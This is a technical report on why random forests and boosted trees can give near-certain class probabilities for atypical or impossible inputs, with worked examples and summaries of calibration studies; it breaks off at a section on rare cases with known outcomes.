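# Confident Predictions from Random Forests on Atypical Inputs, and What Local Explanations Reveal About Them

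## What does a random forest's probability mean, and what makes an input atypical?

A random forest is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction. Analysts use forests mostly on tabular data, where each case is a row of features such as age, income or blood pressure. The task is often to assign a class, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within a month or whether a payment is fraudulent. The forest also gives a probability for the class. This probability can be close to 1 even for an input that a specialist in the field would call strange or impossible, and it does not indicate that the input is unusual. To understand such a prediction, users often turn to a local explanation, which breaks a single prediction down into contributions from its features. Judging either the probability or the explanation requires knowing how the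 forest computes the probability.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that each compare one feature with a threshold, such as whether the patient is older than 60 or whether the creatinine level is above 1.4. The learning algorithm starts with all the training cases at a single node, tries the available thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes. A common measure of separation is the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class proportions. It equals 0.5 for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a node with only one class. Suppose five of ten patients returned to hospital. If a threshold at age 60 leaves one returner among the five younger patients and four among the five older ones, the index falls from 0.5 to 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32 in each group. The algorithm repeats the search within each group and stops when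 a node is pure, meaning that all its cases share a class, or when it reaches a limit on depth or size.

Each end node, or leaf, corresponds to a rectangular region of the feature space, and every input in that region gets the same output. Together the regions cover the whole space, including the parts outside the range of the training data.

A single deep tree fits noise in its training sample, so changing a few training cases can produce a rather different tree. Leo Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), defined a forest as a collection of randomised trees that vote on the class. The trees are usually randomised in two ways. First, each tree learns from a bootstrap sample, which the algorithm creates by drawing N times with replacement from N training cases, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The chance that a given case is left out is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches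 1/e as N grows, and *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (2026) accordingly puts the average share of cases left out at about 37%. Second, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The default subset size in scikit-learn, according to its user guide *Ensembles*, is the square root of the number of features, so 25 features give five candidates per split. The trees then make partly different errors, and averaging their predictions cancels some of them.

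Boosting, the main alternative, builds trees one after another, fitting each to correct the errors of the sum of the earlier trees. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−F)), then converts the final sum F into a probability between 0 and 1.

### Two probabilities from one forest

There are two common ways to read a probability off a forest. In Breiman's definition each tree casts one vote for a class, and the share of votes can serve as the probability. scikit-learn instead takes from each tree the class proportions in the leaf where the input falls, and averages those proportions over the trees. The results can differ a good deal. Suppose an input reaches these leaves in a forest of three trees:

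| Tree | Training cases in the leaf | Positive cases | Proportion | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | positive |
| B | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | positive |
| C | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | negative |

Two of the three trees vote positive, so the vote share gives the positive class a probability of 0.67. The average of the leaf proportions is (0.60 + 0.55 + 0.05)/3 = 0.40, which makes the predicted class negative. If the leaf in tree C instead held 13 positive cases out of 20, the average would be 0.60, a mild preference for the positive class, but the vote share would be 1.00.

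Because of that jump, Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, call it unprincipled to treat a vote share as a probability. If the true probability at some input is 0.7 and every tree estimates it well, every leaf proportion is near 0.7, so every tree votes positive and the vote share is 1. The vote share can be near 0.7 only if about three trees in ten wrongly estimate the probability to be below 0.5. Choosing the right class is much easier, because 251 correct votes are enough in a forest of 500 trees.

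Olson and Wyner show that a forest can classify as well as possible and still estimate probabilities poorly. They drew 1,000 training points with 50 features, only one of which affected the class. The probability of the positive class was 0.3 when that feature was negative and 0.7 otherwise. When each split was chosen from a single random feature, the forest's probabilities bunched towards 0.5. When each split was chosen from 30 random features, they centred on the true values of 0.3 and 0.7. Both forests misclassified about 30% of new cases, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on such data, so the difference in the quality of their probabilities did not show up in their error rates.

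In everyday use, however, voting and averaging usually give the same result. Standard settings let trees grow until their leaves are pure, and a pure leaf has a proportion of exactly 0 or 1, which is also its vote. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) notes that the two methods are exactly equivalent when fully developed trees classify every training case correctly. In *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers*, Kalman and Moscovich (2026) found that with scikit-learn's default settings, at least 99% of the individual tree outputs were exactly 0 or 1 on 26 of 27 datasets. On the remaining dataset, which concerned sepsis, the figure was 12.77%. (Leaves can stay mixed when, for example, two cases have identical features but different outcomes, because a tree cannot separate them.) Rounding each tree's output to 0 or 1 changed almost none of the forests' predicted classes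 on any dataset, including the sepsis one. Where leaves are mixed, though, rounding can still change the forest's probability, for instance from 0.9 to 1.

Some forest software is designed to avoid pure leaves. According to its documentation, the R package ranger has a separate "probability forest", which by default stops splitting nodes at a size of 10, compared with 1 for ordinary classification. The leaves therefore tend to contain a mixture of classes, and a single tree can output a probability such as 0.8.

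When a forest averages its trees' probabilities, the result is the weighted share of training cases that are positive. Each case's weight depends on how many trees put it in the same leaf as the input, and on how many other cases share those leaves. Olson and Wyner use this interpretation to relate forests to kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of nearby cases. The weights in a forest always add up to 1, however far the training cases are from the input.

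### Confidence, calibration and overconfidence

The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts. With two classes it runs from 0.5 to 1, so a forest that gives readmission a probability of 0.04 predicts "no readmission" with a confidence of 0.96.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.8 to a thousand cases, it is right about the class in roughly 800 of them. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) distinguishes this from a much stricter property, where the stated probability matches the true probability for each individual input. Ordinary calibration only has to hold on average across the inputs that receive the same probability. The paper's example is a forecaster who gives the home team a 60% chance in every match. If home teams win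 60% of the time, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

The difference matters a great deal for unusual inputs. Suppose a forest makes predictions for 1,000 patients, each with a confidence of 0.95, and 900 of the patients are similar to the training cases while 100 are unlike them. If the forest is right about 882 of the first group and 68 of the second, it is right about 950 in total and is perfectly calibrated at that level. But a patient in the second group has only a 68% chance of a correct prediction, despite the reported confidence of 95%.

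Overconfidence means that stated probabilities are more extreme than the evidence or the observed frequencies support. Probabilities can be checked against frequencies only where there are enough comparable cases with known outcomes, as with the 100 patients above. No such frequency exists for a single record that describes an impossible patient, so a near-certain prediction for it counts as overconfident because the training data contain nothing that would justify it. Pure leaves push the probabilities of individual trees towards 0 and 1, and Shaker and Hüllermeier, reviewing earlier work on decision trees, name the search for pure leaves as a cause of this bias. Averaging over trees reduces the bias where the trees disagree, but how overconfident real forests are has to be measured.

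### What makes an input atypical

An atypical input is one that the training data represent poorly. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, give a formal version for an input x and a class y:

a(x) = −max over y of log P(X = x | Y = y)

P(X = x | Y = y) is the density at x within class y, or how common inputs like x are in that class. The formula uses the density from the class where x is most common, and the minus sign makes the score high when even that density is low. For example, if an odd-looking dog would be even more unusual as any other animal, its score comes from its density among dogs. In practice these densities are unknown, so analysts must estimate them or use a stand-in such as the distance to the nearest training case.

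An input can be poorly represented in the training data in several ways. Suppose a hospital trains a forest on 20,000 admissions of patients aged 0 to 96. A record with an age of 130 lies outside the training range, and a check on each feature's minimum and maximum would catch it. The same check would pass a patient who weighs 4 kg and is 180 cm tall, because the data include newborns of that weight and adults of that height, but no patient with both. A 95-year-old with unremarkable readings is within range and plausible, but if the data include only eleven patients over 90, that region of the feature space is sparse and any output there is based on few cases.

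The hospital might also apply its forest to records from another hospital, whose laboratory uses different equipment or whose doctors admit milder cases. These records are out-of-distribution, which means they come from a different source than the training data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues stress that this term is narrower than "atypical", since the 95-year-old is atypical but comes from the same source as everyone else in the data. An out-of-distribution record can also be hard to recognise from its values, because each reading and each combination of readings may be ordinary even though the link between readings and outcomes differs at the second hospital.

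A domain expert judges whether an input is strange from knowledge of the world, whereas its atypicality depends on one particular set of training cases. Many databases use 999 as a code for a missing value. A cholesterol reading of 999 would startle a cardiologist, but if one record in ten carries the code, the hospital's forest has 2,000 examples of it. Its probability for such patients may be quite accurate, since a missing test can itself be informative (doctors may not order one for patients who seem well). Conversely, a forest trained on the records of elderly male veterans has no case like a healthy woman of 30 in her second pregnancy, but she is a routine patient, and nothing in her record would prompt a clinician to doubt the prediction.

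Whether an input is atypical can also change with the training data. If the engineers removed every record with a 999 before training but the live system still sends the code, the cardiologist would still find the reading absurd, and it would now also be absent from the training data. Expert review and comparison with the training data are therefore separate checks, and each can miss inputs that the other catches.

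### Confident and atypical

Yuksekgonul and colleagues cross typicality with confidence and name the four resulting cases. Their illustrations come from image recognition:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical input | Reliable: an ordinary photograph of a golden retriever | Ambiguous: a picture that fits both "hog" and "comic book" |
| Atypical input | Extrapolation: a toy hog, with nothing similar in the training data | Untrustworthy: an origami hog |

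This report is about predictions in the bottom left cell, where the forest has high confidence about an atypical input. In the bottom right cell, the user at least has a reason to be careful, because the confidence is low. In the bottom left, the user sees the same number as for the golden retriever. The prediction may well be correct, but the confidence is a poor reason to believe it.

The scheme is easy to apply to forests because it needs only a confidence and some measure of atypicality, but the evidence for it comes from other models. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested neural networks for images and text, and a language model used as a classifier, and found that among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. They also proved that overconfidence grows with atypicality in a simplified setting, logistic regression (a model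 that passes a weighted sum of the features through a sigmoid) on normally distributed data. The proof does not cover forests, because a forest's output changes in steps from leaf to leaf.

The ambiguous picture and the toy hog also involve different kinds of uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020) describe aleatoric uncertainty as the effect of randomness in the outcome itself, as in a coin flip. It appears in the hospital's data when patients with the same recorded values fare differently. If half of them return, 0.5 is the right answer, and data from ten thousand more such patients would not change it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. The pregnant patient is an example, since a few hundred records of pregnant women would show the forest's builders how such patients fare.

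Low confidence can reflect aleatoric uncertainty quite well, because mixed outcomes among similar patients produce mixed leaves or disagreement among the trees. The forest's probability does not directly reflect epistemic uncertainty. A leaf with two training cases, both positive, has a proportion of 1, and so does a leaf with 200 cases, all positive. Both proportions count equally in the forest's average, although a third patient in the small leaf could easily have lowered its proportion to 0.67.

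## Why do the trees agree about an input unlike any they were trained on?

A forest's prediction is confident when most of its trees place the input in leaves dominated by one class. The trees often agree about an input unlike their training cases, even though those cases provide no evidence about it. This happens because each tree only compares the input's features with thresholds, so an impossibly high value passes the same tests as an ordinary high one.

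### Leaves without outer limits

The class proportion that a tree outputs for class k in leaf r is

P(class k | leaf r) = N_rk / N_r

where N_r counts the training cases in the leaf and N_rk those of class k. The formula contains no distance. An input beside the leaf's training cases and an input a million units away get the same probability, provided that both fall in the leaf. Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, trace the overconfidence of forests to this constancy. The leaves at the edge of the training data extend over all the space beyond it, so every distant input lands in one of them.

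These leaves have no outer limit because trees choose their thresholds from the midpoints between training values, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (Numata and Tanaka, 2020) describes. Suppose the two highest readings of a blood marker in the training data are 380 and 400. The highest threshold any tree can use is then 390, so no split on that marker can separate a reading of 400 from one of 4,000. The outermost leaf covers everything above its last threshold, and the same holds at the lower end of the range.

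Once a feature exceeds its highest threshold in any tree, raising it further therefore doesn't change the forest's output. If two inputs differ only in the marker and both readings are above the highest marker threshold, every comparison gives the same result for both, so they reach the same leaf in every tree and get the same probability. A leaf also has no limits on features the tree did not test on the way to it. If a tree tests only height and age on the way to a leaf, inputs can reach that leaf with any weight, including the 4 kg recorded for a patient who is 180 cm tall.

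A forest's output can become constant well inside the range of the training data. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) describes a forest that predicts a planet's radius from features such as the mass and temperature of its star. When the researchers varied only the stellar mass for one planet, the predicted radius was constant above 1.6 times the Sun's mass, although the training data reached 2.8. When they varied only the stellar temperature for another, the prediction was constant below 4,500 K, although the training data went down to 2,560 K.

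This weakness is familiar in regression, where a forest predicts a quantity. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) notes that each prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes, so it can never fall outside their range. This caused problems in forecasts of corn yields for years hotter and drier than any in the training data. *Progression* (2024) compared four methods in simulations with test inputs far outside the training range, and the ordinary forest performed worst in every scenario.

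The weakness is harder to notice in classification. A yield forecast that doesn't account for an extreme drought looks wrong once the harvest is in, but a probability of 0.96 looks ordinary, and no outcome can contradict it if the input describes an impossible patient. Forests do have one advantage over logistic regression. As a feature grows, logistic regression's weighted sum keeps growing and pushes the probability closer to 0 or 1, whereas a forest's confidence stops rising after the last threshold, though it doesn't fall either.

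A tree could account for distance if its leaves stored more information. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) distinguishes the region a leaf covers from the box that its training cases span. BART is a Bayesian model that adds up many small trees. An input inside the leaf but outside the box is "exterior" for that tree, and the same input may be exterior for some trees and interior for others. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes leaves whose stated uncertainty grows as an input moves away from their training cases. Dey and colleagues replace the constant in each leaf with a density that fades with distance. An ordinary forest uses only the thresholds and the class proportions.

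### A forest of ten trees

The effect is easy to calculate in a small forest. Suppose ten trees use a blood marker and the patient's age to predict whether a tumour is malignant. The training data cover 200 patients, 100 of them with malignant tumours, and the highest marker reading is 400. Each tree makes a single split on one of the two features, chosen at random. To keep the proportions exact, every tree uses all 200 patients instead of a bootstrap sample.

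Six trees split on the marker at 80. All 100 patients above this threshold have malignant tumours and none of the 100 below it do, so the proportions of malignant cases in the leaves are 1.0 and 0.0. The other four trees split on age at 55. Of the 100 older patients, 90 have malignant tumours, and of the 100 younger patients, 10 do, so the proportions are 0.9 and 0.1. Each threshold is the median of its feature in the training data.

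Input A is a patient aged 75 with a marker reading of 100,000, which is 250 times the training maximum. A doctor would suspect a wrong unit or a misplaced decimal point. The forest gives this patient a probability of malignancy of

(6 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.96

Input B has the same reading but an age of 25. The six marker trees still output 1.0, while the four age trees now output 0.1, so the average is (6 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.64. The table also includes ordinary patients for comparison and an input with a negative reading, which no blood test could produce.

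| Input | Marker | Age | Six marker trees | Four age trees | Probability of malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 75 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary older patient | 150 | 75 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| B | 100,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary younger patient | 150 | 25 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Negative reading | −50 | 25 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The forest has only four possible outputs, one for each combination of a high or low marker with a high or low age. Input A gets the same probability as a 75-year-old with a reading of 150. For the negative reading, the forest predicts "benign" with a confidence of 0.96. If the trees voted instead of averaging, the confidence would be 1.00 for both input A and the negative reading.

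The probability for B is lower because the trees disagree about how a high marker, which points to malignancy, and a low age, which points away from it, combine. This disagreement comes from the conflict between the two features, not from the impossible marker value. All six marker trees agree on that value, and a 25-year-old with a reading of 150 also gets 0.64.

The 0.64 is also a poor estimate for the ordinary younger patient. Ten of the 200 training patients were under 55 with a marker above 80, and all ten had malignant tumours. The forest's prediction is therefore uncertain where the few relevant training cases all had the same outcome, yet almost certain for a reading that no patient could have. Counting the training patients who share all ten leaves with an input would not flag A as unusual, since the count is 90 for A and 10 for B.

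### Shared data and shared features

The trees in a real forest vary more than these ten, but they still have much in common. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the training cases, so any two trees share about 40% (0.63²) of all the cases. More importantly, every bootstrap sample comes from the same training set. If no patient in that set has a reading above 400, no bootstrap sample contains one. Resampling can show how much a prediction depends on which patients are drawn, but it can't add kinds of patients that the hospital never recorded.

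A feature that separates the classes much better than the rest makes the trees more alike. If each split chooses from five randomly selected candidates out of 25 features, a given feature has a 0.2 probability of being a candidate at any one split. Along a path of ten splits, the probability that it is a candidate at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. Most paths will therefore test the strong feature, and most trees will send an extreme value of it to the same side.

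Olson and Wyner describe the limiting case, in which the trees are so correlated that the vote share must go to 0 or 1. Their example is a set of one-split trees grown on bootstrap samples. The ten-tree forest would behave this way if every tree had both features available. All ten would split on the marker, because it separates the training classes perfectly, and A and B would both get a probability of 1.00. B's probability is below 1.00 only because each tree is restricted to one randomly chosen feature.

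Olson and Wyner's simulation with one informative feature among 50 shows the same influence on a larger scale. They plotted the training cases that shared leaves with one test point. With 30 candidate features at each split, those cases were concentrated on the test point's side of the informative feature's threshold, but with only one candidate, many came from the other side. Having more candidates therefore keeps irrelevant cases out of the average, but it also lets more trees rely on the same feature when its value is absurd.

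Growing the trees to full depth removes another source of uncertainty. Suppose the four age trees in the example make a second split, on the marker. The older group consists of 90 patients with high markers and malignant tumours and 10 with low markers and benign ones, so a threshold near 80 separates the classes perfectly, as it does in the younger group. Every leaf in the forest is now pure, and the probability rises from 0.96 to 1.00 for A and from 0.64 to 1.00 for B. For the ordinary younger patient, the change is an improvement because it matches the ten similar patients in the training data. For B, the probability rises without any new evidence about readings of 100,000.

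Dey and colleagues simulated this behaviour with forests of 500 trees, each split until its leaves were pure. They used five arrangements of two classes in a plane, such as interlocking spirals, with 10,000 training points whose two features both lay between −1 and 1. Outside this square, out to −5 and 5 on each feature, the forests' average confidence stayed close to 1. Dey and colleagues also asked people how confident they were about points in similar plots. Among the 126 participants whose answers they analysed, confidence fell towards 0.5 far from the data.

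In a table with 25 features, an unusual record may be high on one predictor and low on another, and trees that test different features may then disagree. This kind of conflict lowered the probability for B, but it has little chance to arise in simulations with two features. The simulations by Dey and colleagues therefore show that forests can remain almost certain far from their data, but not how common this is in practice.

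Adding more trees makes the forest's answer look more dependable without solving the problem. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) trained ten separate forests at each of several sizes, from one tree to 64, on a simple regression problem. Larger forests agreed more closely with one another, particularly in the gaps between training points, because averaging over more trees reduces random variation. Suppose that at some input a randomly grown tree outputs 1 with a probability of 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of the output is then 0.3 for one-tree forests and 0.3/√64, or about 0.04, for 64-tree forests. Getting the same probability after retraining a large forest with a new random seed shows that there are enough trees, but the training data may still contain nothing similar to the input.

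### When a forest averages over more cases

*Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) treats the forest as a smoother, a method that predicts by averaging the outcomes of training cases. It shows that the forest averages over more cases when an input is less like the training data. This finding seems to conflict with confident predictions on atypical inputs. If averaging over more cases always lowered confidence, forests would have built-in protection against such inputs.

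They write the forest's probability as the weighted share of positive training cases:

p(x) = Σ s_i(x) y_i

Here y_i is the outcome of training case i, with 1 for malignant and 0 for benign. Its weight s_i(x) is an average over the trees, where each tree contributes 1/N_r if the case falls in the same leaf as x and 0 otherwise. To measure how widely the forest spreads its weights, Curth and colleagues use an effective number of neighbours, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If ten cases have a weight of 0.1 each, the sum of squares is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If one case has all the weight, the effective number is 1.

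When trees are grown to full depth without bootstrapping and each leaf holds a single training case, every tree places a training case in its own leaf and returns that case's outcome. The effective number of neighbours is then 1, however many trees there are. A new input lands in a leaf with some training case, which may differ from tree to tree.

Curth and colleagues illustrate this with two training cases. Suppose one patient is young with a low marker and a benign tumour, and the other is old with a high marker and a malignant tumour. A split on age and a split on the marker separate the two equally well, so each tree chooses between them at random. A new patient who is young with a high marker joins the malignant case in a tree that splits on the marker and the benign case in a tree that splits on age. A forest with equal numbers of each kind of tree averages the two neighbours and outputs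 0.5.

To test whether smoothing grows with distance, Curth and colleagues simulated 500 training cases with five features and a numerical outcome. They created test inputs by adding a random offset to every feature of every training case, and gradually increased the size of the offsets. Single full-depth trees always used one neighbour. When only some features were candidates at each split, forests of 50 such trees used more neighbours as the offsets grew. The forests did not change, so the extra smoothing came only from the change in inputs.

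Whether this lowers a classifier's confidence depends on the classes of the additional cases. Suppose each of 50 full-depth trees places an input with a different training patient, so the forest averages over 50 patients instead of one. If 20 of them have benign tumours and the rest have malignant ones, the predicted probability of malignancy is 0.60. If all 50 have malignant tumours, it is 1.00, the same as with a single malignant neighbour. In a regression like the one in the experiment, each additional case usually changes the average because its outcome is different. With two classes, many cases have the same outcome, and averaging over those cases doesn't change the prediction.

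Both effects appear in the ten-tree forest with single splits. A patient in a marker leaf gets a weight of 0.6/100, or 0.006, from the six marker trees, and a patient in an age leaf gets 0.4/100, or 0.004, from the four age trees. A patient in both gets the sum, 0.010.

| Training patients | Number | Tumours | Weight of each for A | Weight of each for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker above 80, over 55 | 90 | malignant | 0.010 | 0.006 |
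| Marker above 80, under 55 | 10 | malignant | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Marker below 80, over 55 | 10 | benign | 0.004 | 0 |
| Marker below 80, under 55 | 90 | benign | 0 | 0.004 |

The prediction for A uses 110 of the 200 patients, with an effective number of neighbours of about 105. The prediction for B uses 190, with an effective number of about 176. The forest smooths more for B, as Curth and colleagues would predict for a rare combination of features, and its confidence falls because many of the extra patients have benign tumours. For A, the forest uses the same weights as for a 75-year-old with a reading of 150.

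This is true of extreme values in general. The weights depend only on the leaves that an input reaches, so beyond the last threshold they stay constant, as the probability does. Moving a reading from 500 to 100,000 adds no neighbours. In the experiment of Curth and colleagues, the offsets affected all five features at once. This creates new combinations of values as well as extreme ones, and new combinations give the trees more opportunity to disagree. Their finding is therefore compatible with that of Dey and colleagues. A forest tends to lose confidence when its trees match an unusual input to training cases of different classes, but it can stay certain when the input lies beyond the edge of a region where one class dominates.

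### Boosted trees

Boosted trees also have unbounded outermost leaves, so their output is constant beyond the last threshold. They reach high confidence differently, because the model adds the trees' outputs instead of averaging them. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) point out in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* that each tree depends on the earlier ones, so a single tree cannot count as a separate model the way a tree in a forest can. Comparing the outputs of individual boosted trees therefore does not measure agreement.

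*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) writes the sum in a form that resembles the forest's weighted average:

F(x) = F_0(x) − γ Σ_t Σ_i K_t(x, x_i) g_it

F_0 is the starting value and γ is the learning rate, which scales down each tree's contribution. K_t(x, x_i) is the weight of training case i in tree t. If x and x_i fall in the same leaf, the weight is 1 divided by the number of training cases in that leaf, and otherwise it is 0. g_it is the gradient of the loss for case i just before tree t is added. With the usual loss for classification, it is the current probability minus the true class, so −g_it is the remaining error. As in a forest, the weights in each tree add up to 1 for any input.

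The sum can nevertheless build up to near-certainty. Suppose a model starts at F = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and an input shares a leaf with the same malignant cases in every tree. The initial probability is 0.5, so the remaining error is 0.5 and the first tree adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to F. Later trees add less as the error shrinks. The probability reaches about 0.90 after 100 trees and about 0.99 after 1,000, even though every tree uses the same supporting cases. In a forest, 1,000 trees that each output 0.9 still average to 0.9. A boosted model's confidence on an atypical input depends partly on how long it was trained.

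The bounded weights can also help on unusual inputs. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* compared boosted trees with neural networks, whose corresponding weights have no such bounds, on test sets with increasing shares of inputs far from the centre of the data. In a regression task on house data, the neural network's error grew faster than the boosted trees' error. A constant output can be a fairly safe guess for a moderately unusual house, but the model has no basis for its prediction when the input is impossible.

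Boosted trees can also become less confident on unfamiliar data. In experiments with ordered classes, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) found that disagreement between separately trained boosted models was not always the best signal of an out-of-distribution input. It suggests that such inputs end up in leaves with a mixture of classes, which raises the uncertainty of each model's own predictions. Uncertainty won't rise this way if the training cases in the outermost leaves all belong to one class.

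## How often is the confidence wrong?

On ordinary test data, a random forest's probabilities are sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough, depending on the depth of the trees and on how well the features separate the classes. There is less evidence about atypical inputs. Analysts can compare the forest's confidence with the outcomes of rare but genuine cases, but there are few of these. Impossible records and records from an unrelated source have no correct class, so researchers can measure how confident a model is about them but not how often it is wrong.

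### Patients similar to the training cases

Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, investigated a result from their earlier work on ovarian tumours. A random forest had distinguished five tumour types almost perfectly on its training data, which usually means that a model has fitted noise, yet it did about as well on new patients as the best of the other models. They trained forests of 500 deep trees on three clinical datasets and compared them with multinomial logistic regression.

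The measure was the polytomous discrimination index, which is the probability that the model, given one random patient from each class, correctly identifies the patient from a randomly chosen class. Random guessing scores 1 divided by the number of classes.

| Data | Patients | Guessing | Forest, training | Forest, test | Regression, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of ovarian tumour | 8,398 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
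| Outcome of head injury | 12,548 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Type of stroke | 15,141 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Heatmaps of the predicted probabilities help explain the drop from training to test data. Each map covered two numerical features, such as age and the blood marker CA125, while the other features stayed fixed. The regression's probabilities changed smoothly across the map, but the forest's peaked around each training patient of the class being mapped. Where many of these patients were close together, the peaks merged into a broad area of high probability. An isolated patient produced a separate peak, but test patients of the same class tended to fall elsewhere on the map.

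Barreñada and colleagues think that these isolated peaks often do little harm because a new patient of that class is unlikely to land in exactly the same place, which explains why the forest's average performance holds up. This is less reassuring for a patient of another class who does land on a peak, because the forest raises that patient's predicted probability largely because of one training case.

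The probabilities were fairly accurate in two of the three datasets. For ovarian tumours, calibration was much better on the test data than on the training data, and for head injuries it was decent for the two most common outcomes. For strokes, it was poor on both training and test data.

### The calibration slope

Data on real patients record outcomes but not true risks, so Barreñada and colleagues also simulated patients whose true risk followed a logistic model. They used 48 data-generating mechanisms, which differed, for example, in the number of features and in how well the true risk separated the classes. They combined each mechanism with training sets of 200 or 4,000 patients and a minimum node size of 2 or 20. The minimum node size is the smallest number of cases that a split may leave in a node, so a low value gives deep trees. For each of the 192 resulting scenarios, they simulated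 1,000 training sets. They tested the forests on 100,000 new patients from the same mechanism.

To measure overconfidence they used the calibration slope. The analyst converts each predicted probability p to log-odds and fits a logistic regression to the observed outcomes:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

A slope b of 1 means the predictions have the right spread. If b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, so the forest is overconfident. If b is above 1, they are not extreme enough.

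On the test data, the median slope ranged from 0.45 in the most overconfident scenario to 2.34 in the most underconfident one. If a is 0 and the slope is 0.45, patients with a predicted probability of 0.95 have the event only 79% of the time. With a slope of 2.34, patients with a predicted probability of 0.80 have it 96% of the time.

Most forests had test slopes closer to 1 than these extremes. The median slope was 0.92 in the 114 scenarios where the forests ranked almost every training patient with the event above every training patient without it, and 1.10 in the other 78 scenarios. Forests that fit their training data almost perfectly were therefore only slightly overconfident on typical new patients.

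The slopes on the training data ranged from 1.10 to 19.4, so the forests were underconfident there in every scenario. The cause is the bootstrap. A training patient appears in the samples of about 63% of the trees, and if those trees are deep, nearly all of them reproduce the patient's outcome. The other 37% were not trained on that patient. If they give an average probability of 0.30 to a patient who had the event, the forest's probability is 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.30 = 0.74, which is too low for a group of training patients who all had the event. The training slope also had almost no relation to the test slope across scenarios (a rank correlation of −0.11), so an analyst can learn very little about calibration on new cases by checking it on the training cases.

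A larger minimum node size raised the test slope and improved the ranking of new patients. A larger training set also tended to raise the slope, but did not bring it to 1. Where the slope was already above 1 with 200 training patients, it was even higher with 4,000. When Barreñada and colleagues tuned the minimum node size on their real data, the best values were 8 for ovarian tumours, 261 for head injuries and 591 for strokes, compared with the 2 used for the heatmaps. They advise against fully grown trees when the aim is to estimate probabilities.

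### Depth, overlap and the number of features

Forests can also be badly underconfident. In a simulation by Olson and Wyner, choosing each split from a single random feature pushed the probabilities towards 0.5, although a tree with one split on the only informative feature would have estimated the true probabilities well. They report the same pattern for forests that average leaf proportions instead of counting votes, even with a very large training set. More data does not correct the probabilities if most splits use irrelevant features.

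Shaker and Hüllermeier, in their study of forest calibration, explain why both shallow and deep trees can give poor probabilities. They use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, summed over the classes. Its expected value has three parts:

expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss measures the gap between a stated probability and the true frequency among all inputs that receive it. The grouping loss arises because these inputs may have different true probabilities. The irreducible loss comes from the randomness of the outcomes, and no model can lower it. In a small example with one feature, Shaker and Hüllermeier calculate the parts for three trees:

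| Tree | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| One split | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Split until every leaf is pure | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.35 | about 0.75 |

The tree without a split is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every input the same probability. One split separates high-risk inputs from low-risk ones and worsens calibration only slightly. Splitting until the leaves are pure makes the total worse than not splitting, because every probability is then 0 or 1. The pure tree still sorts the inputs into only two groups, and a single unusual training case puts some of them in the wrong one.

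Averaging across trees makes a forest's predictions less extreme, but tree depth still affects calibration. On simulated data with two features and overlapping classes, Shaker and Hüllermeier got better calibration with a maximum tree depth of 4 than with 2 or 8.

Shaker and Hüllermeier then varied the overlap between the classes, using 1,000 cases and between 2 and 20 features. Forests with scikit-learn's default settings gave overly extreme probabilities when the classes overlapped heavily and there were few features. Using five times as many trees did not fix this. Adding features made the trees more varied and reduced the problem. They note that such heavy overlap is rare in practice.

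One study compared forests on 30 real datasets by Brier score and by expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Forests with tuned settings were in the best group on both measures, as were some methods that recalibrate the probabilities afterwards. Forests with default settings were in the best group on Brier score but not on calibration error, although most methods had similar calibration errors. These rankings show that the default settings leave some room for improvement, but not how many confident predictions were wrong.

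### Rare cases with known outcomes

All these figures are averages over test cases from the same source as the training data, so atypical inputs hardly affect them. They can hide overconfidence about unusual patients, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients who all received a confidence of 0.95.

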